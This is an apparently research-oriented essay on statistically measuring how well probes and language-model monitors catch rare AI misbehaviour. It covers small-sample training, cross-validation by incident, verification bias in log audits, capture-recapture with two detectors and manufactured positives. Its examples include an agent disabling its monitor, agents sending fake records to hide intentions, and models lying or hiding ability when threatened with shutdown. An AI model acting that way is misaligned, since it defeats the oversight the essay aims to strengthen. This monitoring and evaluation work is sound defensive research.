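Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting the best result alongside the best result obtained with shuffled labels. The hypothetical developer could do something similar by labelling 12 random negatives as positive, three from each of four unrelated tasks, and repeating its whole search. Any apparent success at distinguishing those 12 from the other negatives would come from the search.

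### What twelve positives do to the fit

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event. They studied wars, which occurred in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries. When the training data has many negatives but few positives, it shows accurately how high negatives can score, but the lowest-scoring positive in it is usually well above the lowest that could occur. The fitted boundary therefore ends up too close to the positives.

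For a model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in the intercept, where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of an event among $n$ observations:

$$E(\hat b - b) \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

If positives are rare, this bias is about $-1/(2n_P)$, where $n_P$ is the number of positives. With 12 positives it is $-0.042$, which makes the estimated odds about 4% too low. This is much smaller than the intercept shift of 3.7 that came from sampling the negatives, and neither matters much to a developer that sets its threshold using negatives.

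Perfect separation is a more serious problem. It occurs when a flat boundary can put every positive on one side and every negative on the other. Making the weights larger then always improves the fit, because it pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The weights grow without limit, and ordinary logistic regression has no solution. The data also can't determine the probe's direction, because many boundaries separate the training transcripts equally well.

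This is normal with activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, describe Thomas Cover's result that if the labels in a large dataset are assigned by coin toss, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate the two classes when there are more than half as many features as examples. The model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) has activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the result suggests that a probe could separate about 4,600 transcripts with meaningless labels. Candès and Sur calculated that if the classes are imbalanced, with 90% of the labels the same, the number of features needs to be only 25.5% of the number of examples, which raises the limit to about 9,000 transcripts.

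A small calculation shows how little perfect separation means. Suppose that the $p = 2{,}304$ activations are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages for positives and negatives are a distance $\delta = 5$ apart. The ideal probe would score transcripts along the line between those averages, and would flag 97% of positives at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The developer has to estimate the line from the average of $n_P$ positives and the average of $n_N$ negatives, and random error in each of the 2,304 numbers tilts it. On new transcripts, positives then score higher than negatives by about

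$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + p/n_P + p/n_N}}$$

standard deviations. With 12 positives and unlimited negatives this is 1.7, and the probe catches only 8% of new positives. The 12 that it was trained on score about 14.7 standard deviations above the negatives, so it flags every one of them.

Real activations are strongly correlated, so they have fewer effective dimensions and the damage should be smaller. A developer can also reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only the directions in which activations vary most. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* kept 200 such directions when it evaluated its probes' accuracy. In the calculation above, cutting 2,304 dimensions to 200 without losing any of the difference between the groups would raise recall on new positives from 8% to 78%. The developer can find these directions from ordinary traffic without using any positives, but the method fails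 if the dangerous behaviour shows up mainly in directions in which ordinary traffic varies little.

### Penalties that keep the weights finite

The usual remedy for separation is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood, the quantity that logistic regression maximises. Firth's penalty and ridge regularisation do this in different ways:

$$\text{Firth: } \ell(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|I(w)| \qquad\qquad \text{Ridge: } \ell(w) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

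Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood and $I$ is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Its determinant shrinks towards zero as predictions approach 0 and 1, so Firth's extra term stops the weights from growing without limit. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) proved that the resulting estimates are finite in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*.

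For a table of four counts, Firth's method amounts to adding 0.5 to each count. Suppose a detector flags all 12 positives and 12 of 12,000 negatives. The ordinary odds ratio is infinite because the detector missed no positives, but after adding 0.5 to each count it is about 24,000.

These added half-counts also distort the predicted probabilities. In an example with 6 events among 105 people, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021, *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*) show the average predicted probability rising from 5.7% to 6.4%. They suggest resetting the intercept afterwards so that the average matches the observed event rate. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses Firth's method with this correction for small trials in which ordinary logistic regression fails.

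Firth's method is a poor choice for training a probe on raw activations. Puhr and colleagues show that a model with $p$ features behaves as if the data had $(p+1)/2$ extra events. With 2,304 features, that would be more than 1,150 artificial positives against 12 real ones. If there are more features than transcripts, the determinant in the method's penalty is zero for any weights, so the method fails. It is better suited to a small model, such as one that combines a probe's score with session length.

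Ridge regularisation works with any number of features. At its solution,

$$\lambda w = \sum_i (y_i - \hat\pi_i)\,x_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and $\hat\pi_i$ is the predicted probability. If the penalty is strong, the weights are small and every transcript gets nearly the same prediction. The sum is then proportional to the difference between the average positive and the average negative, so heavy regularisation turns logistic regression into the simple probe in the calculation above. A weaker penalty can adapt more closely to the data, but it also has more room to fit accidents.

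Ridge predicted individual probabilities most accurately in all but one of the 45 scenarios that Puhr and colleagues simulated. They used models with only ten features and more than 20 expected events, and excluded the few datasets with perfect separation, so the result is encouraging for probes but not directly applicable. The developer also has to choose $\lambda$ for ridge, and choosing it by its results on the positives brings back the problem of picking the best of several detectors.

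### Training a probe on one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe can learn from a few positives if it has many negatives. For spam detection, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9b's activations on emails from the Enron-Spam dataset. For honesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the MASK benchmark, which establishes a model's beliefs with neutral questions and then pressures it to answer differently. They kept only examples where the model could give the right answer, so that the probes would have to detect spam or dishonesty and not gaps in its knowledge.

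They trained each probe on 1 to 10 positives with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated this with ten random shuffles of the data. They also tested the spam probes on text messages from a different dataset. The table gives the average change from using many negatives instead of an equal number, for the five types of probe with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

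| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Adding negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, at least on data like the training data. This may be explained by the formula for the probe's separation, in which going from equal numbers of positives and negatives to unlimited negatives helps as much as doubling both groups, as it does for the power of a case-control study. In the example with 12 positives, unlimited negatives would raise the AUC from 0.81 to 0.88.

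The loss of recall on text messages matters to developers because they want to catch incidents unlike the ones they have. A probe trained with 1,750 Enron emails as negatives may learn to distinguish spam from Enron's correspondence rather than from legitimate messages in general. The hypothetical developer could reduce this risk by drawing negatives from many kinds of task.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives in this way worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling worked best. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance generally got worse, especially when the probe had started with very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim think the probes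 began to learn the style of the generated text, and when they read the synthetic emails, some were very similar to one another. They did not try this on the honesty task. (Using artificial positives to test a detector raises further doubts.)

The study shows that a handful of positives can be enough to train a useful probe, but not that a handful is enough to test whether the probe is useful. Every figure in the table comes from held-out test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, drawn from datasets that also supplied up to 150 positives for training. A developer with only ten positives could train the same probes but could not calculate these figures. The developer would also have a result from one set of ten positives rather than an average over ten shuffles, and could not know in advance which five types of probe would do best.

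In their main experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the settings in advance because a developer with so few positives could not spare any for tuning. In an appendix, they tuned the regularisation by cross-validation but did not count the positives used for tuning, so those results apply to a developer with more positives than the graphs indicate.

### Testing by incident

Cross-validation lets a developer use every positive for both training and testing, without testing any probe on positives it was trained on. The developer leaves out part of the data, trains a probe on the rest, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this with a new probe until each part has been left out once.

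Cross-validation should leave out a whole incident at a time. Suppose a developer has 12 positive transcripts, three from each of four incidents. If it leaves out one transcript at a time, the training set still contains two others from the same incident, and a probe could pass by recognising the incident. If it leaves out one incident at a time, it trains four probes on nine positives each and tests each probe on the three transcripts from the left-out incident. If the probes caught 11 of the 12 positives with the first method but only 7 with the second, the 7 would be the better guide to future incidents. Negatives from the same machines and tasks as the left-out incident should also be kept out of training, and each probe needs its own threshold because scores from different probes are not on the same scale.

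The result measures the training procedure, not any one probe. The developer will presumably deploy a fifth probe trained on all 12 positives, which leaves none to test it on. *Estimating misclassification error* warns against reading a cross-validated error rate as the error rate of a particular trained classifier. The fifth probe will probably be a little better than the other four because it is trained on more positives. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* found that estimated error rises as cross-validation leaves out more data, and here each round leaves out a quarter of the positives and one of only four incidents.

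Cross-validation tends to underestimate error if the developer uses it to choose settings and then reports the score of the best one. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features of pure noise, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The best-scoring setting had an apparent error rate below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one kind and 38% for the other.

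Nested cross-validation almost removed this bias. It repeats the whole search for settings inside each round, using only that round's training data. For the invented developer, each outer round leaves out one incident. An inner loop trains a probe with each setting on two of the other three incidents (six positives), scores it on the third, and rotates until each of the three has been used for scoring. The developer then retrains with the best-scoring setting on all three and tests on the incident left out at the start. With 20 settings, this means training 240 inner probes and 4 outer ones, which takes little compute.

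Each search within nested cross-validation uses only nine positives from three incidents, so it may pick a different layer every time. Nested cross-validation measures the search's performance without inflating it, but doesn't improve the search. With four incidents, it is usually wiser not to search. The developer can instead choose and record the layer, the penalty and the rule for setting the threshold before looking at the positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim took their layer for Gemma-2-9b from an earlier study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A developer could also choose the settings using a more common misbehaviour in the same model.

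A sealed test gives the cleanest evidence because it tests the probe the developer will actually use. The developer sets some incidents aside, preferably the latest ones, and does not look at them until the probe is final. Boulesteix and Strobl recommend this whenever possible but consider it practical only with about 150 samples or more. The table compares the options for the invented developer. Its last two columns give the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall if the probe catches every incident in the test.

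| Procedure | Positives for training | Positives for testing | Bound, counting transcripts | Bound, counting incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on other material, test on all | 0 | 12 from 4 incidents | 78% | 47% |
| Leave one incident out, settings fixed | 9 at a time | 12 from 4 incidents | 78% | 47% |
| Nested cross-validation | 9 at a time, 6 in the inner loop | 12 from 4 incidents | 78% | 47% |
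| Seal the last two incidents | 6 | 6 from 2 incidents | 61% | 22% |
| Seal the last incident | 9 | 3 from 1 incident | 37% | 5% |
| Train on all, wait for new incidents | 12 | none yet | none | none |

The bounds for the two kinds of cross-validation are only approximate, because the four probes share most of their training data. The method in the first row keeps the most evidence about a single probe, and developers can use it if they can train on artificial examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained its probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on separate datasets. Its best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best language-model reader caught 55%.

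If the developer needs its real positives for training, a reasonable plan is to fix the settings, leave out one incident at a time for a provisional estimate, and then train the final probe on all 12 incidents. Each later incident is a sealed test if the developer runs the existing probe on it before adding it to the training set. The test is valid only if the developer could have discovered the incident without the probe, because otherwise the probe could not have failed. If the probe caught all of the next five incidents, the lower bound on its incident recall would be 55%. This bound requires leaving the probe unchanged, because retraining it after each incident would produce five different probes with one test each.

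## Searching logs for cases the detector missed

Developers usually find positives by reading what their detector flags, so the detector has caught every positive they confirm. Recall measured on those positives is therefore 100%, whatever the true recall is.

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its finished probe on a new log of 1,000,000 transcripts. The probe flags 1,000, and reviewers read them all and confirm 20 positives, so precision on this log is 2%. If the probe missed $M$ positives among the other 999,000 transcripts, its recall is $20/(20+M)$, which is 83% if it missed 4 and 17% if it missed 100. The reviewers can't estimate $M$ from the flagged transcripts alone.

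### Verification bias

The same problem arises in medicine when doctors use a test's result to decide who gets the reference test. For example, they usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen in their blood, so few men with low levels find out whether they have cancer. Statisticians use the term "verification bias" for the resulting error.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. If doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they find 82 cases, 80 of which the test caught, so its recall appears to be 98% instead of 80%. Its false positive rate appears to be 53% instead of 10%, because the doctors check only 81 of the 810 healthy people who test negative.

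Precision is still correct in this example, at 47%, because doctors checked everyone the test flagged. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision also becomes biased if other information about the patient affects who is checked. If the developer's reviewers had time to check only 300 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts and chose the most suspicious-looking ones, they would overestimate precision.

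The bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### Weighting a sample of the unflagged transcripts

The remedy is a two-stage design. The detector sorts the transcripts, then reviewers read a sample from both the flagged and the unflagged group. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of reviewed transcripts in each group that turn out to be positive. Then

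$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1 a_1}{n_1 a_1 + n_0 a_0}$$

In Alonzo's example, 830 people tested negative, and doctors checked 83 of them and found 2 cases. The correction scales this up to 20 cases among all 830, which brings recall back to 80 out of 100.

Inverse-probability weighting, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, gives the same answer here and also handles more complicated designs. If reviewers had a probability $\pi_i$ of reading transcript $i$, each positive they find counts $1/\pi_i$ times:

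$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged positives}} 1/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{all positives}} 1/\pi_i}$$

The correction can be very large. Alonzo describes a study of a heart scan in 487 emergency-room patients with chest pain. Doctors gave the reference test to 62.5% of patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative scan. The scan had detected 43 of the 58 cases confirmed by that test, a recall of 74%, but the corrected recall was 24%.

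Both formulas assume that, among people with the same test result, those with the disease were no more likely to be checked than those without it. This may not have been true of the heart patients. If doctors ordered the reference test for the sickest-looking patients with negative scans, the correction would overstate the number of missed cases. Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that drops the assumption and considers every possible outcome for the unchecked patients. By that method, the scan's recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

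A developer can make the assumption true by randomly choosing which unflagged transcripts to review. It has less control over old reviews in which people picked what to read. For such data, Alonzo describes "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a model of which items people checked with a model of which items are positive. These estimators give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

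### Reading 2,000 of the 999,000

The invented developer's reviewers now read 2,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, which takes about 170 hours at five minutes each. They find no positives, so the weighted estimate of recall is 100%. But if the probe missed $M$ positives, the probability that none of them is in the sample is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{2{,}000}{999{,}000}\right)^{M}$$

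This falls to 5% when $M$ is about 1,500, and the rule of three gives the same figure. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the probe missed no more than about 1,500 positives. Since it caught 20, its recall could be as low as 1.3%.

Suppose the probe actually missed 4 positives. The sample of 2,000 had only a 0.8% chance of containing any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, reviewers would have to read a fraction $f$ of the unflagged log that satisfies

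$$1 - (1-f)^4 = 0.95$$

The solution is about 53%, or 527,000 transcripts, which would take about 44,000 hours.

If the reviewers found one of the 4, their estimate would get worse. Each transcript in the sample stands for about 500, so one positive would count as 500 missed cases and the estimated recall would be 3.8%. More than 99% of the time, an audit of this size therefore gives an estimated recall of 100%. Otherwise it gives 3.8% or less, so the estimate is never close to the true 83%. The estimated number of missed cases is correct only as an average over many audits, since 0.8% of 500 is 4. After one positive, the exact 95% interval would run from about 13 missed cases to about 2,800, or a recall of 61% down to 0.7%.

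Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 2008). In their example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan, and doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. Doctors also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected recall is 57% if 5 of those 40 have cancer, 77% if 2 do, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none do.

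Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked only 10%, mostly those with high test scores. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of simulations. They calculate that a study of 100 people, all of them checked, would be about as precise. They cite a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected recall of 100%. If the doctors had found one case that the test missed, the corrected recall would have been 70%.

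The next table shows how many unflagged transcripts the invented developer's reviewers would have to read, without finding a missed positive, to be 95% confident that recall is at least a given value.

| Minimum recall | Unflagged transcripts to read | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3% | 2,000 | 170 |
| 10% | 16,400 | 1,400 |
| 25% | 47,900 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 133,000 | 11,100 |
| 80% | 393,000 | 32,700 |

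Establishing the minimum in the last row would also take luck. If the probe missed 4 positives, reviewers who read 393,000 transcripts would have an 86% chance of finding at least one, which would lower the minimum they could establish.

Regular audits raise the lower bound on recall, but slowly. Suppose the developer reads 2,000 unflagged transcripts from each of 12 logs like this one and finds nothing, while the probe catches 20 positives in each. The upper bound on missed cases is still about 1,500, but it now covers all 12 logs combined, which contain 240 confirmed positives. The lower bound on average recall is therefore about 14%.

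Random reading is much better at finding large incidents than small ones. If the probe missed all 700 participants in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a sample of 2,000 transcripts would have a 75% chance of including at least one of them, but it would have only a 0.2% chance of including an incident with a single transcript. Once reviewers find a positive, they should look for others from the same incident, but they should not count each of these 500 times, because random sampling did not find them.

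### A two-stage audit of real transcripts

Mohl and colleagues used this design to test their scanners for flawed benchmarks, where positives were much more common than in the invented log. Their plan started from three questions, each of which takes more reading to answer than the one before.

The easiest question for Mohl and colleagues was whether a benchmark's flaw rate is acceptably low, which they defined as below 5%. If a grader recognises a share $s$ of the flawed transcripts and the true flaw rate is 5%, the chance of finding no flaws in $n$ transcripts is $(1 - 0.05s)^n$. They assumed a recall of 80% for people and 50% for scanners, which meant reading about 75 transcripts by hand or 120 with a scanner. Estimating the flaw rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 transcripts if the rate is below 10%. The hardest question was what share of flaws a scanner catches, for which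 they wanted 100 positives.

They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. They reviewed 742 transcripts, but each of the four flaws had fewer than 100 positives. The table gives the results for scanners running on GPT-5.4.

| Flaw | Positives found | Flagged by the scanner | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall (95% interval) |
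| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can access the answer | 62 | 52 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 14 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Answer can be guessed | 19 | 18 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 10 | 9 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

For unclear answer formats, the scanner caught 14 of the 20 positives in the sample, but only an estimated 25% of those in the whole test set. This estimate implies that each missed positive counted, on average, about seven times as much as each caught one.

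Mohl and colleagues also tried counting a transcript as flagged if either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it. For broken tools, this combination caught 9 of the 10 positives. Its weighted recall was 78% (interval 45% to 100%), and the one missed transcript accounts for the entire shortfall from 100%.

Some of the reported intervals are probably too narrow. In the transcripts used to develop the scanners, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught all 10 positives for guessable answers, and the reported interval runs from 100% to 100%. Even without weighting, an exact interval for 10 out of 10 starts at 69%.

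The reviewers of the test set could also see the scanners' output. This probably helped them find flaws, and Mohl and colleagues say some would have been hard to find without it. But it may also have made reviewers more likely to notice flaws a scanner had flagged than flaws it had missed, which would make the measured recall too high.

Mohl and colleagues had so few clear positives during development that they created synthetic ones. For example, they gave agents the correct solution in a hidden instruction, told them not to reveal that they had it, and then removed the instruction from the transcript. All of these agents had access to the answer, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. Many agents did the task honestly anyway, and some of them failed it. The scanners nearly always caught agents that followed an instruction to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it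 online, but the researchers considered those cases much less realistic.

To create another flaw, they had a language model rewrite task instructions to make the answer format unclear. They checked 15 of the rewritten instructions, and 13 had the intended flaw. They used the synthetic transcripts only to improve the scanners and left them out of all reported results.

### Reading more where missed cases are likely

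Reviewers can find more positives for the same effort if they search the logs most likely to contain them. The probe's score is an obvious guide, since a missed positive may have scored just below the threshold.

Suppose the hypothetical developer again has time to read 2,000 transcripts. It reads 1,500 of the 10,000 that scored highest below the threshold and 500 of the other 989,000. If 3 of the 4 missed positives are among the 10,000, the chance of finding at least one of them is 39%, up from under 1%. Each positive found among the 10,000 would count as only 6.7 missed cases, so finding one would give an estimated recall of 75%, which is much closer to the truth than 3.8%.

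Concentrating on high-scoring transcripts gives a weaker guarantee when reviewers find nothing. Because they read only 500 of the lower-scoring transcripts, the upper bound on missed cases rises from about 1,500 to about 5,900. The approach therefore helps only if the missed positives score higher than most negatives. It might not have helped with the attacks that Kramár and colleagues hid in very long prompts, because those attacks barely changed their averaging probe's score.

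Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a more systematic version called adaptive importance sampling. Their method starts with a rough estimate of how likely each item is to be positive, usually based on the detector's own scores. It uses this to choose a small batch for people to label, updates the estimates with the new labels, and repeats. The final calculation weights every labelled item to undo the unequal sampling. When the labels are always correct, their formula for the best sampling probabilities when estimating a recall of $r$ becomes

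$$q(x) \propto P(\text{positive} \mid x) \times \begin{cases} 1-r & \text{if the detector flags } x \\ r & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

If recall $r$ is around 83%, an unflagged transcript should be about five times as likely to be sampled as a flagged one with the same probability of being positive, because a missed positive changes a high recall estimate more than a caught one does. The developer doesn't know $r$ or the probabilities in advance, so the method keeps updating its estimates of them.

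Marchant and Rubinstein tested it by estimating the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, on seven datasets. After 2,000 labels, it had the lowest or joint-lowest error on six. On a dataset where about 1 in 1,000 pairs of product listings described the same product, random sampling and ordinary stratified sampling both had a mean squared error at least ten times higher than the importance-sampling methods. On a balanced set of tweets, random sampling did about as well. Adapting to new labels helped little if the classifier's scores were already good estimates of the true probabilities.

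The invented log is a harder case. The rarest positives in those experiments were about 1 in 3,400, against 1 in 42,000 here. More importantly, the method depends on scores that help locate the missed positives. A missed positive with an ordinary probe score would have a very low chance of selection, so reviewers would probably never see it. If they did, the estimate would count it as a huge number of cases.

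Marchant and Rubinstein's proofs require that every item that could affect the result has some chance of selection and that the weights do not become too extreme. Marchant and Rubinstein also suggest mixing targeted and random sampling for people who want to reuse the labels for other measures, and this limits the weights too. If half the draws are random, no transcript can count more than twice as much as it would in a purely random sample of the same size. If the developer found nothing, its upper bound would then be at most about 3,000 missed cases.

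### Using a second detector

A second detector can find positives that the first one missed, and comparing the two gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish.

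Suppose the probe catches $n_1$ positives, a second detector catches $n_2$, and both catch $m$ of them. The estimated recall of the probe and the estimated total number of positives are

$$\hat r_1 = \frac{m}{n_2}, \qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For example, the developer might run a language-model reader on the whole log and have people check everything it flags. If they confirm 18 positives and the probe also flagged 15 of them, the probe's estimated recall is 15/18, or 83%. Since the probe has 20 confirmed positives, the estimated total is $20 \times 18/15 = 24$. The two detectors together found 23 of these, so an estimated one positive was missed by both. The exact interval for the probe's recall is 59% to 96%, which is far more useful than the interval from 2,000 random transcripts.

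All of this assumes that the two detectors miss positives independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the probe will look better than it is, because it is being tested on positives that were easy enough for the other detector to catch. Writing $r_2$ for the second detector's recall, the estimate approaches

$$r_1 + \frac{\text{Cov}}{r_2}$$

where Cov is the covariance between the two detectors' catches, counting a catch as 1 and a miss as 0. The covariance can be positive even if the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose half of all positives are blatant and half are subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Both have a true recall of 60%. They agree more than chance would predict because the subtle positives are harder for both, and capture-recapture gives an estimate of 75%. In an extreme case, there could be another 40 positives in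 the log that neither detector can recognise. The developer would see exactly the same counts of 20, 18 and 15, but the probe's true recall would be 31%.

Mohl and colleagues' results show this happening with real detectors. For transcripts where an agent could access the answer, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught 52 positives and the Sonnet scanner caught 32. Together they caught 53, including 31 that both caught. From these counts alone, capture-recapture would estimate 54 positives in total and a recall of 31/32, or 97%, for the GPT-5.4 scanner. But reviewers had found 62 positives in the same sample, and the weighted estimate of the scanner's recall was 70%. For the other three flaws, capture-recapture also estimates fewer positives than reviewers had confirmed. The two scanners used the same prompt and differed only in the language model, so it isn't surprising that they missed many of the same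 transcripts.

The best second detector would use different evidence from the first. A language-model reader might, like the probe, have difficulty detecting subtle positives, just as most of Karne's monitors were worse at catching indirect requests. The invented developer could instead look for gaps in the records that its monitoring software sends to a central server. An agent that disables the monitor without comment would leave the same gap as one that explains its plan. Both methods could still miss agents that hide their intentions and send fake records.

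Adding a detector doesn't remove the need to read a random sample of the log. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's method to three screening tests, for studies where the results of several tests decide who gets checked. Two detectors give four possible combinations of results. Reviewers can read everything in the three groups that at least one detector flagged, but the fourth group will contain nearly the whole log, so they still need to sample it at random to check for positives that both detectors missed.

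### Mistakes by the reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every positive they read and never mistake a negative for a positive. Either kind of error can ruin an audit.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested how reliably people find problems in transcripts of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found 15 with defects and the other found 9, including 8 that the first also found. Capture-recapture gives an estimated recall of 8/9, or 89%, for the first annotator and 8/15, or 53%, for the second. Both figures are rough, partly because one of the disagreements was apparently not about a missed defect. They would be too high if some defects were hard for both annotators to see.

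If the hypothetical developer's reviewers recognised only 53% of positives, their sample of 2,000 transcripts would be about as informative as a sample of 1,070 reviewed without missing any positives. The upper bound on missed cases would rise to about 2,800, and the lower bound on the probe's recall would fall to 0.7%.

Reviewers' false positives distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 negatives as positive, they will mislabel about two in a sample of 2,000 unflagged transcripts. Each sampled transcript represents 500 unflagged ones, so those two errors would put the estimate of positives the probe missed at about 1,000, when the true number may be 4. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent positive from the unflagged group.

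A language-model reader can review all 999,000 unflagged transcripts, which removes the sampling error but usually means more mistakes. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, tries to adjust for them. Suppose the reader has recall $r$ and false positive rate $\phi$, and the true share of positives is $\pi$. It flags a share

$$a = \pi r + (1-\pi)\phi$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a - \phi}{r - \phi}$$

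The correction works well when positives are common and the reader's error rates are known precisely, but neither is true in the invented log. Suppose the reader flags 1,100 of the 999,000 transcripts and has 80% recall. The table shows how the result depends on the reader's false positive rate.

| Reader's false positive rate | Estimated positives the probe missed | Estimated recall of the probe |
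| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% | 251 | 7% |
| 0.10% | 126 | 14% |
| 0.11% | 1 | 94% |

The developer would need to test the reader on about 380,000 confirmed negatives to know its false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points. Having people check all 1,100 flagged transcripts would be far easier. That removes the false positives, and the developer then only has to divide the number of confirmed positives by the reader's recall. If people confirmed 3, the estimate would be $3/0.8 = 3.75$ missed positives. But this calculation requires the reader's recall on positives that the probe missed, which may be much lower than its recall on the positives the developer already has.

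The correction fails if the reader flags nothing. The company in Zhang and colleagues' study used an automatic check on its ordering agent's conversations. In one batch of 100, the check found no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With $a = 0$, the formula gives zero defects if the check's false positive rate is zero, and a negative number if it is higher. This holds for any recall above the false positive rate.

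Even when such a check flags some conversations, low recall leaves the true share with defects very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a check that flags 10% of conversations. If its recall is between 18% and 22% and its false positive rate is between 0% and 5%, the true share could be from 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they had not measured the false positive rate and had estimated recall for recurring types of defect instead of individual conversations.

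The check used a language model to judge each conversation, and in one set of 220 conversations the model flagged a suspected bug in 125. But the software counted a conversation as a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule, so it ignored all 125 flags and the failure rate was zero. The company found the defects because people read conversations that had passed.

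## Using manufactured positives

Searching logs takes thousands of hours and may still find nothing, so developers also produce positives on purpose. A developer can make thousands in a day, which almost removes sampling error but doesn't make the positives more representative of real cases. Suppose the invented developer's probe catches 930 of 1,000 manufactured positives. Pooling these with the 10 it caught out of 12 real ones gives a recall of 93%, which is almost entirely determined by the manufactured positives. The developer should report the two results separately and then ask whether the manufactured result is evidence about real cases.

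### From replays to written transcripts

Replays of a real incident are the manufactured positives closest to real cases. The invented developer could restore a session to the moment before the agent disabled its monitor, let the same model continue from there a few hundred times, and keep the runs in which it disables the monitor again. It could also vary the task or the wording of the instructions. Recall on replays carries over to future incidents if those incidents resemble past ones in whatever the detector responds to. Replays can't test whether they do, because each replay belongs to the same cluster as its original and so adds little new information. Replays are better for finding out what a detector depends on. For example, the developer could delete the sentence in which the agent explains why it is stopping the monitor, then check whether the detector still flags the run.

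*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* uses a much looser variation on a real incident. One test set in its benchmark, MOOD, takes its theme from a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. The set has 1,499 new replies in which an assistant seems to want control over the user. It doesn't use the original model or conversation.

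Pressure gives a model a motive to misbehave without telling it to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their honesty probes, applies such pressure and found that leading models had a substantial tendency to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, told a model that it would be permanently shut down if its chess rating went above 1200, then asked it to choose between two moves. In settings like this one, where a model hides an ability, every model they tested lied more than 76% of the time. A detector's recall on such positives carries over to real misbehaviour if the model takes the situation as real and the motives are similar. A threat of deletion may affect a model's activations quite differently than a monitor that merely slows down a task would.

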